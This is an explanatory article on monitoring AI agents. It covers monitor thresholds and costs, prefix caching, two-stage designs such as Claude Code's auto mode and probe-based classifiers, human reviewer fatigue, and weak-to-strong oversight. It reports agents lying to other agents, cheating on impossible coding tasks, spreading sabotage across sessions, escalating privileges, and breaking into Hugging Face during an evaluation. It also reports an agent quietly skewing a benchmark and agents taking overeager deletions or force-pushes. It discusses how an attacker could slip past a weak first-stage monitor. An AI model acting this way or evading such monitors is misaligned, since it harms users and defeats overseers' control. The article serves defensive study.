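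Kimi K3, Gleipnir's teacher, caught nearly twice as many hacks as Gleipnir 27B but raised more than five times as many false alarms. Across false-positive rates up to 20%, the two performed about equally, with a pAUROC@20 of 0.673 for Gleipnir 27B and 0.652 for Kimi K3. Most of Kimi K3's lead in the table may therefore come from a threshold that turned out too low for these runs. GPT-6 Luna's threshold was almost exactly 1, because it had given 8% of the earlier harmless trajectories a score of at least 0.999, so hardly any hack could exceed it. The comparison is also imprecise, because the hacks come from only five problems and the dataset lacks the text of tool errors.

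Gleipnir did much better on a smaller set of cheats by one agent, Qwen3.8-27B, on coding tasks that were impossible to pass honestly. The 4B monitor flagged 75% of the 57 cheats and the 27B monitor flagged 84%, with no false alarms. The agent nearly always disclosed the cheat in its code or comments, which probably made the cheats easier to detect. When Ferrao and Kumar removed the comments, the 4B monitor's recall fell to 50%, while the 27B monitor's rose slightly to 89%. In a second set of runs, removing comments lowered neither monitor's recall.

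### Old thresholds in new settings

A monitor can rank unfamiliar misbehaviour well and still fail to flag it. In another of Ferrao and Kumar's tests, agents in a simulated laboratory each had to persuade a second agent to run a diagnostic that would make it lose its own delivery. Both Gleipnir monitors ranked the 30 agents that lied above the 52 that were honest with an AUROC of about 0.90. But at the thresholds from the earlier benchmarks, the 4B monitor flagged none of the liars and the 27B flagged five. Kimi K3 flagged 18, along with one honest agent. The 27B monitor gave a typical liar a score of 0.56, which was high for that laboratory but below the monitor's threshold of 0.73.

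The same thing happened when agents spread sabotage over several work sessions. On attempts to gain unauthorised privileges, the 4B monitor ranked the attacks at least as well as the 27B, but it flagged 5 of the 19 attacks, while the 27B flagged 13. The rankings are rough because there were only nine honest sessions for comparison.

An operator who moves a monitor to a new setting should reset its threshold using harmless runs from that setting. This requires no examples of the new misbehaviour, but it doesn't help if the monitor fails to reliably score misbehaviour above harmless runs. On the programming problem with the faulty test, Gleipnir 4B's AUROC was 0.558, so no threshold would have cleanly separated the hacks from the honest solutions.

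## What monitoring costs and how long it takes

Every check uses computing power, and if the monitor runs before the action, the agent has to wait for it. The amount of computation depends on how much text the monitor reads and writes, how often it runs, and how many answers the operator averages into one score. Unlike monitors that read the transcript, probes add little computation because they reuse the agent's own.

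### From tokens to a bill

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge one price for each token a model reads and another for each token it writes. Pramod and colleagues calculate the cost of monitoring one trajectory from these prices. In slightly simpler notation than theirs:

cost = a · Σ r_t + b · N · Σ w_t

Here r_t is the number of tokens the monitor reads at check t, w_t is the number it writes in one answer, and N is the number of answers averaged. Each token costs a to read and b to write, and both sums run over all the checks. The total cost is the price of everything the monitor reads plus the price of everything it writes, and the writing part grows with the number of answers.

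N appears only in the second part because a server can read the transcript once and then write several answers. Not every provider offers this, so Pramod and colleagues took only one answer from each commercial model, though they averaged five from the models they ran themselves. Sending the same request five times would have multiplied the cost of reading as well as writing.

Suppose an agent takes 20 actions, each of which adds 600 tokens to the transcript. The monitor costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, and each answer with reasoning is 400 tokens long. Leaving out the policy text, monitoring this one run costs:

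| Set-up | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | 12,000 | 400 | $0.014 |
| A check after every action | 126,000 | 8,000 | $0.166 |
| The same, averaging five answers | 126,000 | 40,000 | $0.326 |
| A check after every action, one-token answer | 126,000 | 20 | $0.126 |

Checking every action means 20 times as many answers, but the reading also grows more than tenfold, because the monitor starts again from the beginning each time. It reads 600 tokens at the first check, 1,200 at the second and 12,000 at the last. For n actions of m tokens each, the total is

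m + 2m + … + nm = m · n(n + 1)/2

The number of tokens the monitor reads grows roughly with the square of the run's length. If the agent takes 40 actions instead of 20, the monitor reads 492,000 tokens, nearly four times as many. For an agent that works all day, re-reading would soon make up most of the cost.

### Prefix caching

A monitor could avoid this by reading only the latest action, but it would then miss harm that is visible only in the sequence of actions. Prefix caching lets it use the whole transcript without reprocessing it at every check. In most language models, adding text at the end doesn't change what the server has already computed, so the server can keep those results in memory and process only the new tokens. In the example, it would process 12,000 tokens over the whole run instead of 126,000.

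Caching works only if the start of the prompt stays exactly the same from one check to the next, so the operator should put the policy before the transcript and avoid editing or shortening earlier messages. Caching is impossible with models whose processing of early tokens depends on later ones, such as the decision models Decider and Drex Max.

Some providers pass on the saving. Ferrao and Kumar found that cached tokens cost between a twentieth and a tenth of the normal reading price for four OpenAI models. At a tenth of the normal price, the cost in the last row of the table would fall from $0.126 to about $0.023.

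### Gleipnir on a rented GPU

Ferrao and Kumar measured what their Gleipnir monitors cost to run on a single Nvidia B200, which they rented for $7.99 an hour. They sent 96 agent trajectories, averaging 12,430 tokens each, one at a time. The 27B monitor processed 50,788 tokens per second, or about 183 million an hour, at a cost of $0.0437 per million tokens.

The table shows the price and the median time per trajectory after each improvement. The first row is what commercial providers charge for reading with a base model of the same size.

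| Set-up | 4B, per million tokens | 27B, per million tokens | 4B, median time | 27B, median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial API | $0.0300 | $0.1950 | – | – |
| Rented GPU, one-token output | $0.0215 | $0.1022 | 94 ms | 452 ms |
| With low-precision arithmetic | $0.0139 | $0.0475 | 61 ms | 208 ms |
| With unneeded work removed | $0.0108 | $0.0437 | 48 ms | 192 ms |

One-token output makes the largest difference, but the table leaves out most of it because the first row excludes the price of written tokens. Ferrao and Kumar therefore had the base models write a short analysis and a rating on the same kind of GPU. The 27B model wrote an average of 457 tokens per trajectory, and the 96 trajectories took 533 seconds instead of 55. Writing those 457 tokens took almost nine times as long as reading more than 12,000, because a GPU processes a transcript's tokens in parallel but produces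 an answer one token at a time.

Low-precision arithmetic uses 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to store most of the numbers in the calculation. It cut the 27B monitor's cost by a factor of 2.15 with no loss of accuracy, and the 4B monitor's by a factor of 1.55 with some loss. The last row combines several smaller changes. One of them was a faster program for splitting text into tokens, which takes 0.2 milliseconds. The old program took about 15 of the 4B monitor's 58 milliseconds.

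These prices apply to transcripts of roughly the length tested. The 27B monitor takes 10.8 seconds to process 262,144 tokens, which is about half as many tokens per second as at the tested lengths, so the price per million tokens roughly doubles. Scores may also be less reliable at that length, because Ferrao and Kumar trained the monitors on trajectories no longer than about 30,000 tokens.

### Checking every action

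At $0.0437 per million tokens, reading 12,430 tokens costs about $0.00054, so checking 1,000 trajectories once each costs $0.54. The agents in the 96 trajectories made 1,882 tool calls, about 20 per trajectory. Ferrao and Kumar also measured the cost of a check before each of these calls:

| Checks, per 1,000 trajectories | Gleipnir 4B | Gleipnir 27B |
|---|---|---|
| One per trajectory | $0.13 | $0.54 |
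| Every action, no caching | $1.71 | $6.61 |
| Every action, with caching | $0.92 | $1.79 |

When checking every action without caching, the monitors processed 12.1 times as many tokens as with one check per trajectory. With caching, 87 to 88% of those tokens were read from the cache. The 27B monitor's cost still rose more than threefold, partly because each request has a fixed overhead, however little new text it contains. This overhead is a larger share of the faster 4B monitor's cost, so caching helps it less. Checking every action costs about the same using the 27B monitor with caching as using the 4B monitor without it.

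Which model is cheaper can also depend on how often the monitor runs. At its list price of $0.02 per million tokens, Decider v1.2 costs about $0.25 per 1,000 trajectories if it checks each one once, less than half as much as Gleipnir 27B. But Decider has to reprocess the whole transcript at each check, so checking before every action costs about $3.00 per 1,000 trajectories, compared with $1.79 for Gleipnir.

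Caching saves more on longer runs. Ferrao and Kumar built an artificial session that grew to just over a million tokens and had the 4B monitor check it 598 times. This took about 10 minutes with caching, compared with an estimated 2 hours and 8 minutes without it. Checking a random 7.2% of the actions, the share that reached the reviewer in the Codex snapshot, took about an eighth of the time needed to check them all. Skipping actions reduces the time by less than it reduces the number of checks, because the monitor must still read everything that happened between checks.

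Caching has two drawbacks. It slightly changes the order of the calculations, which can change the scores. The average change was 0.010 to 0.015, but one score from the 4B monitor moved by 0.55. A change that large could reverse a verdict, although the overall ranking hardly changed. The saved results also occupy GPU memory throughout a session, and Ferrao and Kumar have not tested how to manage this for many agents at once.

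### A monitor 229 times cheaper than Claude

On Ferrao and Kumar's six test benchmarks, where trajectories are somewhat shorter than in the speed test, Gleipnir 27B costs $0.414 per 1,000 trajectories. Claude Opus 4.6, the reasoning monitor whose accuracy Gleipnir matched, costs $94.794, or 229 times as much.

The untrained base model, Qwen3.8-27B, costs $1.848 on the same benchmarks when a commercial provider runs it and it answers with one token. Replacing Claude with this model therefore makes monitoring 51 times cheaper, and running it on the optimised GPU makes it another 4.5 times cheaper. Training improves accuracy but does not lower the cost. Ferrao and Kumar point out that an untrained model of the same size would cost just as much to run on their system.

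Most of the factor of 51 probably comes from the smaller model's lower price per token rather than its shorter answers. At commercial prices, Qwen3.5-27B costs $2.775 when it writes an analysis and $1.848 when it answers with one token, so the shorter answer saves only a third. The difference was tenfold on the rented GPU because that GPU handled one request at a time. Commercial providers can generate answers for many customers at once, which uses the hardware far more efficiently.

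The comparison also assumes that the rented GPU never sits idle. At full speed it could score about 460,000 of these trajectories a day, and few operators have that many. Renting it around the clock costs $192 a day whatever the volume:

| Trajectories per day | Gleipnir 27B, per 1,000 | Times cheaper than Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 460,000 | $0.41 | 229 |
| 100,000 | $1.92 | 49 |
| 10,000 | $19.18 | 5 |
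| 2,000 | $95.88 | 1 |

At 10,000 trajectories a day, even the untrained model from a commercial provider would cost about a tenth as much as renting a GPU all day. The price for Claude also leaves out discounts for cached text and for requests that can wait. But Ferrao and Kumar calculate that a long-term rental contract at $3.44 an hour could raise the factor from 229 to 532, with both figures assuming a GPU that is always busy.

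A small operator can avoid most of the idle time by collecting the day's trajectories and scoring them together. Gleipnir 27B would take about half an hour to score 10,000 of them. Including a few minutes to download and start the monitor, the rental would cost around $5. But this only works if nobody needs the scores immediately.

### When the delay matters

With caching, a blocking check by Gleipnir 27B delays the agent by 41 milliseconds on average, or less than a second over a run of 20 actions. (The real delay would be a little longer, because Ferrao and Kumar sent the requests from the same machine, with no network delay.) A 27B model that writes a short analysis takes about 5.4 seconds per check, or nearly two minutes for the same run.

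The delay from longer reasoning would be hard to tolerate. In the tests by Fayyazi and colleagues, the agents' turns took between 5.8 and 30 seconds, so a 33-second call to the prompted monitor before every action would more than double the length of a run. An operator who wants a slow monitor to block actions therefore has to use it on only a few of them. OpenAI does this in Codex by reviewing only actions that would leave the sandbox.

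Blocking also makes it harder to keep a GPU busy. When Ferrao and Kumar sent the 27B monitor eight requests at a time, it processed only 5% more tokens per second, but the median wait rose from 0.19 to 1.8 seconds. An operator who wants quick answers at busy times needs spare capacity and pays for it even when few agents are running.

When a monitor reviews actions after the agent has taken them, the agent isn't waiting, so the operator can accept long delays in return for lower costs. This helps most with monitors that write out their reasoning. With 64 requests running at once, the 27B base model processed nearly seven times as many tokens per second as it did with one request, but the median request took 59 seconds.

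How late a review can come depends on how quickly the harm happens and whether it can be undone. Pramod and colleagues note that stolen data cannot be recalled. An agent that obeys a planted instruction may send the data off within a message or two, and only a blocking check can prevent that. Other attacks take days, so a monitor that needs several minutes can still stop them.

### OpenAI's 20% and the unmonitored evaluation

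OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% overhead, though this varies substantially between workloads. The system uses probes to check every token the model generates, then passes anything suspicious to increasingly expensive automated investigators.

A reasoning monitor that checks every action could easily use far more than 20% of the agent's computation. The lowest ratio that Fayyazi and colleagues found was four times the computation of the agent's turn, at which a 20% budget would cover checks on one action in 20. Their agents were small, however, and the ratio would be lower for a monitor of the same size watching a much larger agent.

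OpenAI introduced this system after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Its chain-of-thought monitors already covered most internal use of coding agents and many training runs, but not these evaluations. OpenAI says this gap arose because it judged the other workloads riskier, and does not mention cost.

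The attack on Hugging Face was slow enough that reviewing the agents' actions after they happened could still have stopped it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents regained access to the internet on July 8 through a flaw in a service for installing software. On July 10 one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online, and on July 11 agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. On July 19 OpenAI's security staff received the alert that led to the attack's discovery. OpenAI's current targets allow about an hour from detection to a pause, so monitoring that met them could have stopped the activity on the first day.

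OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have given more than a day's warning. This may be optimistic, because during the investigation the company improved its monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. A check that blocks actions might also have helped. In OpenAI's preliminary tests on records of the incident, the Codex reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run.

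Staff would still have needed to respond correctly to an alert. OpenAI's technical report describes an earlier warning, on June 27, when a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the software service to exchange messages, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI is now building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

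The incident also delayed training at OpenAI. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, partly to extend its monitoring, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

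## Using a cheap check first and an expensive check second

Most of an agent's actions are harmless, and many are so plainly harmless that analysing each one at length wastes time and money. An operator can instead run a cheap check on every action and an expensive check only on the actions the cheap one flags.

### What each stage contributes

Suppose the cheap check costs c1 per action, the expensive check costs c2, and the cheap check passes on a share f of all actions. The average cost per action is then

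cost = c1 + f · c2

Cunningham and colleagues use this formula and measure f only on harmless cases, because harmful ones make up a negligible share of real traffic. This makes f the first stage's false-positive rate. On a benchmark where half the cases are harmful, f would be much higher, and the formula would greatly overstate the cost of running the monitor in ordinary use.

A two-stage monitor catches a harmful action only if both stages flag it:

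recall = r1 · r2

The combined recall of the two stages is r1 × r2, where r1 is the share of harmful actions that the first stage flags and r2 is the share of those that the second stage also flags. False-positive rates multiply in the same way. Suppose the first stage flags 95% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones, and the second flags 90% of the harmful actions it receives and 5% of the harmless ones. Together they flag 85.5% of harmful actions and 0.5% of harmless ones. The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it never receives the 5% of harmful actions that the first stage missed, so even a perfect second stage would leave recall at 95%.

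Operators therefore have good reason to set the first check's threshold low and accept many false alarms from it. If c2 is 20 times c1, doubling f from 5% to 10% raises the average cost from 2 to 3 times c1, which is still far below c2.

The first check can use fixed text patterns instead of a model. In *StepShield* (2026), such patterns classify 74.2% of an agent's steps at almost no cost, and GPT-4.1-mini judges the rest. This costs 74.2% less than sending every step to the model. The patterns can also flag a step as harmful without sending it to the model, so the model never checks some of the false alarms.

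### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode has a two-stage monitor. Anthropic published error rates for each stage in March 2026.

Before either stage runs, fixed rules let most actions through. They cover tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later with version control. Users can add their own rules, for instance to always allow a code formatter. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command. The monitor checks what remains, mainly shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. Anthropic's current documentation describes a similar order, except that edits to certain protected files now go to the monitor too.

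In the first stage, the model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then outputs one token, "yes" to block the action or "no" to allow it. It is prompted to err on the side of blocking. If it outputs "no", the action runs. If it outputs "yes", the same model gets the same text in a second stage with a different final instruction, and writes out its reasoning before deciding.

When Anthropic published the figures, both stages ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large general model. The default is now Claude Sonnet 5. The first stage writes only one token, so it takes little compute even on a large model.

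| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms. It also let through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had correctly flagged. Without it, auto mode would miss fewer dangerous actions but interrupt harmless work about 20 times as often.

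The 17% represents 9 of the 52 actions, and with so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a monitor to detect.

If the reasoning stage used 20 times as much compute as the first stage, the average per action would be 1 + 0.085 × 20 = 2.7 units, compared with 20 for reasoning about every action. The saving may be much smaller when both stages use the same model. The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the server can take nearly all of the second prompt from its cache, and the reasoning stage uses compute mainly to generate its output.

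The earlier cost example assumed $1 per million tokens read, $5 per million written and 400 tokens of reasoning. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, checking the twentieth action of that run costs $0.0037 if the monitor reasons every time and an average of $0.0020 with two stages, a saving of just under half. The saving in time is probably larger, because models write tokens much more slowly than they read them.

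### Consent read too widely

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified a dangerous action, such as a deletion or a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared code base. But it wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" wants the agent to tidy a proposed code change, but has not mentioned a force-push. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as permission for the new one.

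This may explain why the reasoning stage lets more dangerous actions through than the first stage. The first stage is instructed to block when in doubt, so it doesn't have to decide what the user meant. When the reasoning stage considers the request, it can give too much weight to something that looks like approval.

Clear instructions have not been enough to prevent this. The prompt Anthropic described in March already told the classifier to treat everything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised, so that "clean up my branches" would not permit a mass deletion. Anthropic tried other wordings but found none whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

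Anthropic has since stopped having the classifier judge consent for some actions. Its documentation distinguishes soft rules, which a user can override by directly describing the exact action, from hard rules, which no request can override. A force-push falls under a soft rule, and sending private data to an outside destination falls under a hard one. Hard rules should prevent this kind of mistake, but users who want such an action have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

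### Harm that more reasoning cannot find

The fixed rules in front of the classifier work like an additional stage, and the classifier likewise never checks a dangerous action that they let through. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 server-administration requests that deliberately left the target or the risk unclear. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and 36.8% of these were edits to project files, which skipped the classifier. For example, when the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents often edited the files that record the system's state.

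Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions in this test. On the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The two miss rates imply that only about 64% of the dangerous actions reached the classifier, so even a perfect classifier would have left about 36% unblocked. These rates are far worse than Anthropic's, but Ji and colleagues chose requests that make authorisation hard to judge, and they do not claim that their result contradicts the 17%.

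Other harmful actions reach the classifier, but the text it reads doesn't show the harm. If a user asks for a fresh build, the agent may run "make clean", a command that normally deletes old build files. But a file in the project determines what the command deletes, and in some projects that could include the source code. Both stages of auto mode read the same text, so the second stage can't find evidence that is missing from it.

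Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks of this kind, in which a tool that the user asks the agent to run also destroys a file. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. They replaced its classifier with their own system, Caper, which takes a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command without network access and shows a reviewing model what changed. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the snapshot. The share of tasks ending in harm fell to 6.9%. Caper also blocked 2.0% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool, compared with 3.9% for auto mode.

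Both systems used GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewing model, so the result is weak evidence of how well Anthropic's own models would have done. But a stricter model would not have solved the problem. When Wu and colleagues gave their reviewer the whole conversation without the observed changes, it prevented much of the harm but blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks, because it could not distinguish them from the dangerous ones. A second stage may therefore be more useful if it gathers new evidence than if it only reasons for longer. If the command is run first, restoring a snapshot cannot undo anything that has left the machine, so Caper cuts off the network, even though some legitimate commands need it.

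### What happens after a block

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without trying to get around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending the session. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user decides on further actions. This limit also stops an agent that keeps looking for a version of a dangerous command that the classifier will allow.

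In *Running auto mode in production*, an article published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto contained a block. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. With a false-positive rate of 0.4% and independent errors, they would cause a block in 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 checked actions. The figure does suggest that blocks are rare enough for people to tolerate.

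A person can also serve as the second stage. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a human reviewer. The formula for recall still applies, but a person's r2 depends on f. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that reviewers tire as the number of requests grows, so sending them every action can be less safe than sending them fewer.

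### People and auto mode on the same commands

In Claude Code's manual mode, the user has to approve most actions that could change something. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high rate alone does not show that users are careless. However, the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than individual commands.

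Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out how often people notice a dangerous command. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

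| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, only slightly more than auto mode alone. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate did not change with session length. The testers' decline fits the fatigue described in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, though they missed most of the commands even at the start.

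Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. The design probably also helped auto mode, because each dangerous command replaced an unrelated request and so had little connection to the user's instructions. The classifier therefore rarely had to decide whether the user had agreed to the command, which was the question behind most of its earlier misses. These factors are unlikely to account for a gap of 75 percentage points, but the gap could be much smaller for a careful engineer working on an important system. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

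Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

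### Probes as the first stage

Auto mode saves compute by generating less text, but a large model still reads the transcript at every check. An operator with access to the model's activations can use a probe for the first stage, which takes even less compute.

In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tested two-stage monitors on prompts about biological weapons. They tried various methods as the first stage and used their largest and best classifier as the second. The moving-average probe and the single retrained layer worked best as first stages. With either one, the two-stage monitor used less than a tenth of the computation needed to run the large classifier on every prompt, with no significant loss of accuracy.

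The retrained layer is the better classifier on its own, but the probe was the best first stage for budgets below 5% of the large classifier's compute, because it leaves more of the budget for the second stage. In the illustrative figures, the retrained layer uses 4.25% of the large classifier's compute and the probe uses 0.1%. With a 10% budget, the retrained layer can therefore pass on 5.75% of prompts to the large classifier, and the probe 9.9%. With a 5% budget, those shares fall to 0.75% and 4.9%.

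Some of the two-stage monitors did slightly better than the large classifier alone, even though a weaker classifier had screened its input. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to errors that the two classifiers do not share. Suppose the large classifier alone flags 90% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones, and the first stage forwards 99% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the pair flags 89.1% of harmful prompts but only 0.2% of harmless ones. The operator can then lower the large classifier's threshold until false alarms are back at 1%, and will probably catch more than 90% of harmful prompts. But if the first stage forwards every harmless prompt that the large classifier wrongly flags, false alarms stay at 1% and the only effect of adding the first stage is that fewer harmful prompts are caught.

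This advantage might disappear against a determined attacker. The people who wrote the attack prompts had been trying to get past other classifiers, and anyone who learns to fool the weak first stage avoids the strong second one.

### From a small model to a probe in Anthropic's chatbot

Anthropic later built two versions of this design to block help with weapons of mass destruction. In the first version described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.), a small trained model checked conversations and passed about 10% of them to a trained Claude Haiku 4.5. The small model cost about a third as much to run as Haiku. If Haiku costs 1 unit per conversation, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so any large further saving had to come from the first stage.

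In the second version, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the small model and passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The probe costs almost nothing to run, so the formula gives 0.055 units, about an eighth of the earlier cost. This agrees with the saving Cunningham and colleagues report.

The table compares both versions with two older systems. One used separate classifiers for the user's prompt and the chatbot's answer, and the other used a single classifier that read them together. The last column counts attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

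| System | Relative cost | Real traffic refused | Serious attacks found per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Small model, then Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

Part of the saving in the third row comes from newer models and more efficient software, which alone cut the single classifier's running cost to about a third. The last column is based on very few successful attacks (only one for the version with the probe), so the differences among the lower three rows could be due to chance. But the large saving did not visibly weaken the protection.

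The version with the probe also combines the two stages differently from auto mode, where the second stage's verdict replaces the first. If z_probe and z_classifier are the two scores before their conversion to probabilities, the final score for a conversation that reaches Haiku is

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives a conversation a score of 3, which is highly suspicious, and Haiku gives it −1, which is mildly reassuring. The final score is 1.2, so the probe's score outweighs Haiku's. With the usual method, the final score would be −1 and the conversation would probably continue.

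Averaging helps only if the two stages make different mistakes. On a set of attempted attacks, Haiku's scores agreed less with the probe's than with the small model's, and combining Haiku with the probe improved detection more than combining the two text classifiers. In a related test on stored conversations, running a probe first and then averaging the two stages' scores detected more attacks than Haiku 4.5 alone, with about a hundredth of the computation. Auto mode's stages use the same model and read the same text, so they probably share more of their mistakes, and averaging their scores would probably help less.

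## Whether a weaker monitor can oversee a stronger agent

A two-stage monitor needs a good judge for its second stage, but a company testing its most capable model has no stronger model to judge it. The company could use a second copy, but if the model has goals of its own, the copy may share them. Most methods in AI control therefore use a weaker monitor that the developers have better reason to trust. A weaker monitor is also usually cheaper to run.

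The difference in general ability between the monitor and the agent is called the capability gap.

### Arguments for and against

The main reason for optimism is that judging an action can be easier than performing it. Checking a finished sudoku takes a minute, even if solving it took an hour. An agent that tidies a code base may solve problems that its monitor could not, but if it deletes branches that the user didn't ask it to delete, the monitor can object just by comparing the command with the user's request.

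The monitor also has advantages that don't depend on ability. It can read the whole record, including the results of actions the agent had to choose without knowing how they would turn out. It can also use tools. In tests of Caper, the reviewing model did much better once it could see which files a command had changed, because it no longer had to predict the command's effect.

Judging an agent's work is easier than doing it only if the monitor can follow the work. If an agent rewrites part of an encryption program, a flaw may be visible only to a reader who knows the mathematics. Running the program helps only if the monitor can choose inputs that expose the flaw.

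The agent may also give a reason that the monitor cannot refute. The agent that removed duplicate questions from a safety benchmark always kept the easier copy and described this as an improvement in data quality. A monitor that does not identify why the choice of copy matters has no grounds for rejecting that explanation. If it rejected every explanation it could not check, it would block much of a stronger agent's honest work.

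So a weak monitor may be good enough to catch some kinds of harm but useless for others. Experiments can show which kinds it catches, but one well-known line of research on weak and strong models addresses a different question.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper, examines whether a weak model can teach a strong one. The weak model stands in for humans, who may one day have to supervise models smarter than themselves.

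Their experiment has three steps. They train a small model on correct labels for some task and measure its accuracy (the weak performance). They then have the small model label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels (the weak-to-strong performance). Finally, they train the same large model on correct labels to see how well it could have done (the strong ceiling). The result is the performance gap recovered:

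PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on its labels 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels 90%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.5. It would be 0 if the large model had only learned to copy the small model's answers, and 1 if the small model's mistakes had not lowered the large model's accuracy.

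Burns and colleagues tested this with models from the GPT-4 family. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when the loss included an extra term that rewarded confidence in its own predictions. Burns and colleagues suggest that the large model already has most of the abilities the task requires, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task to perform.

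These results provide little evidence about whether a weak monitor can detect harm. The experiment improves the large model, which gives the final answers, but the small model in the example is still right only 60% of the time. When a weak model is the monitor, it gives the final verdict. The large model in the experiment also has no reason to mislead the small model that teaches it, whereas an agent with a hidden goal would look for the cases that its monitor gets wrong.

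An operator could build a strong monitor by training a strong model on a weak model's labels. But the operator would then have to trust the strong model, which using a weak monitor was meant to avoid. The method also did particularly badly at predicting which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer, the tested task closest to monitoring. A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), attributes the method's limits mainly to the weak model and the training objective, and warns that a strong model can overfit to weak labels if it trains on them for too long.

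### Oversight games

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured more directly how the capability gap affects oversight. They had language models play games in which one side attempts some misbehaviour and the other tries to stop it, and rated each model's skill with Elo, the system used in chess.

An Elo rating has no meaning by itself, but the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If the overseer has a rating of E_G and its opponent has E_H, the overseer wins with probability

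p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer wins 50% of games when its rating equals its opponent's, 24% when its rating is 200 points lower, and 9% when it is 400 points lower.

Each model in the study has a general rating and two more for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. The general ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which of two models' answers people prefer. A 400-point gap in general ratings does not necessarily give the weaker model a 9% chance of winning a particular game, because greater general ability may help one side more than the other. Engels and colleagues therefore fitted a line for each role that relates general ability to skill in the game. The fit can include flat stretches where a model is too weak to play at all or already plays as well as possible.

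The last column of the table gives their estimates for a general gap of 400 points.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Side that gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among the players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
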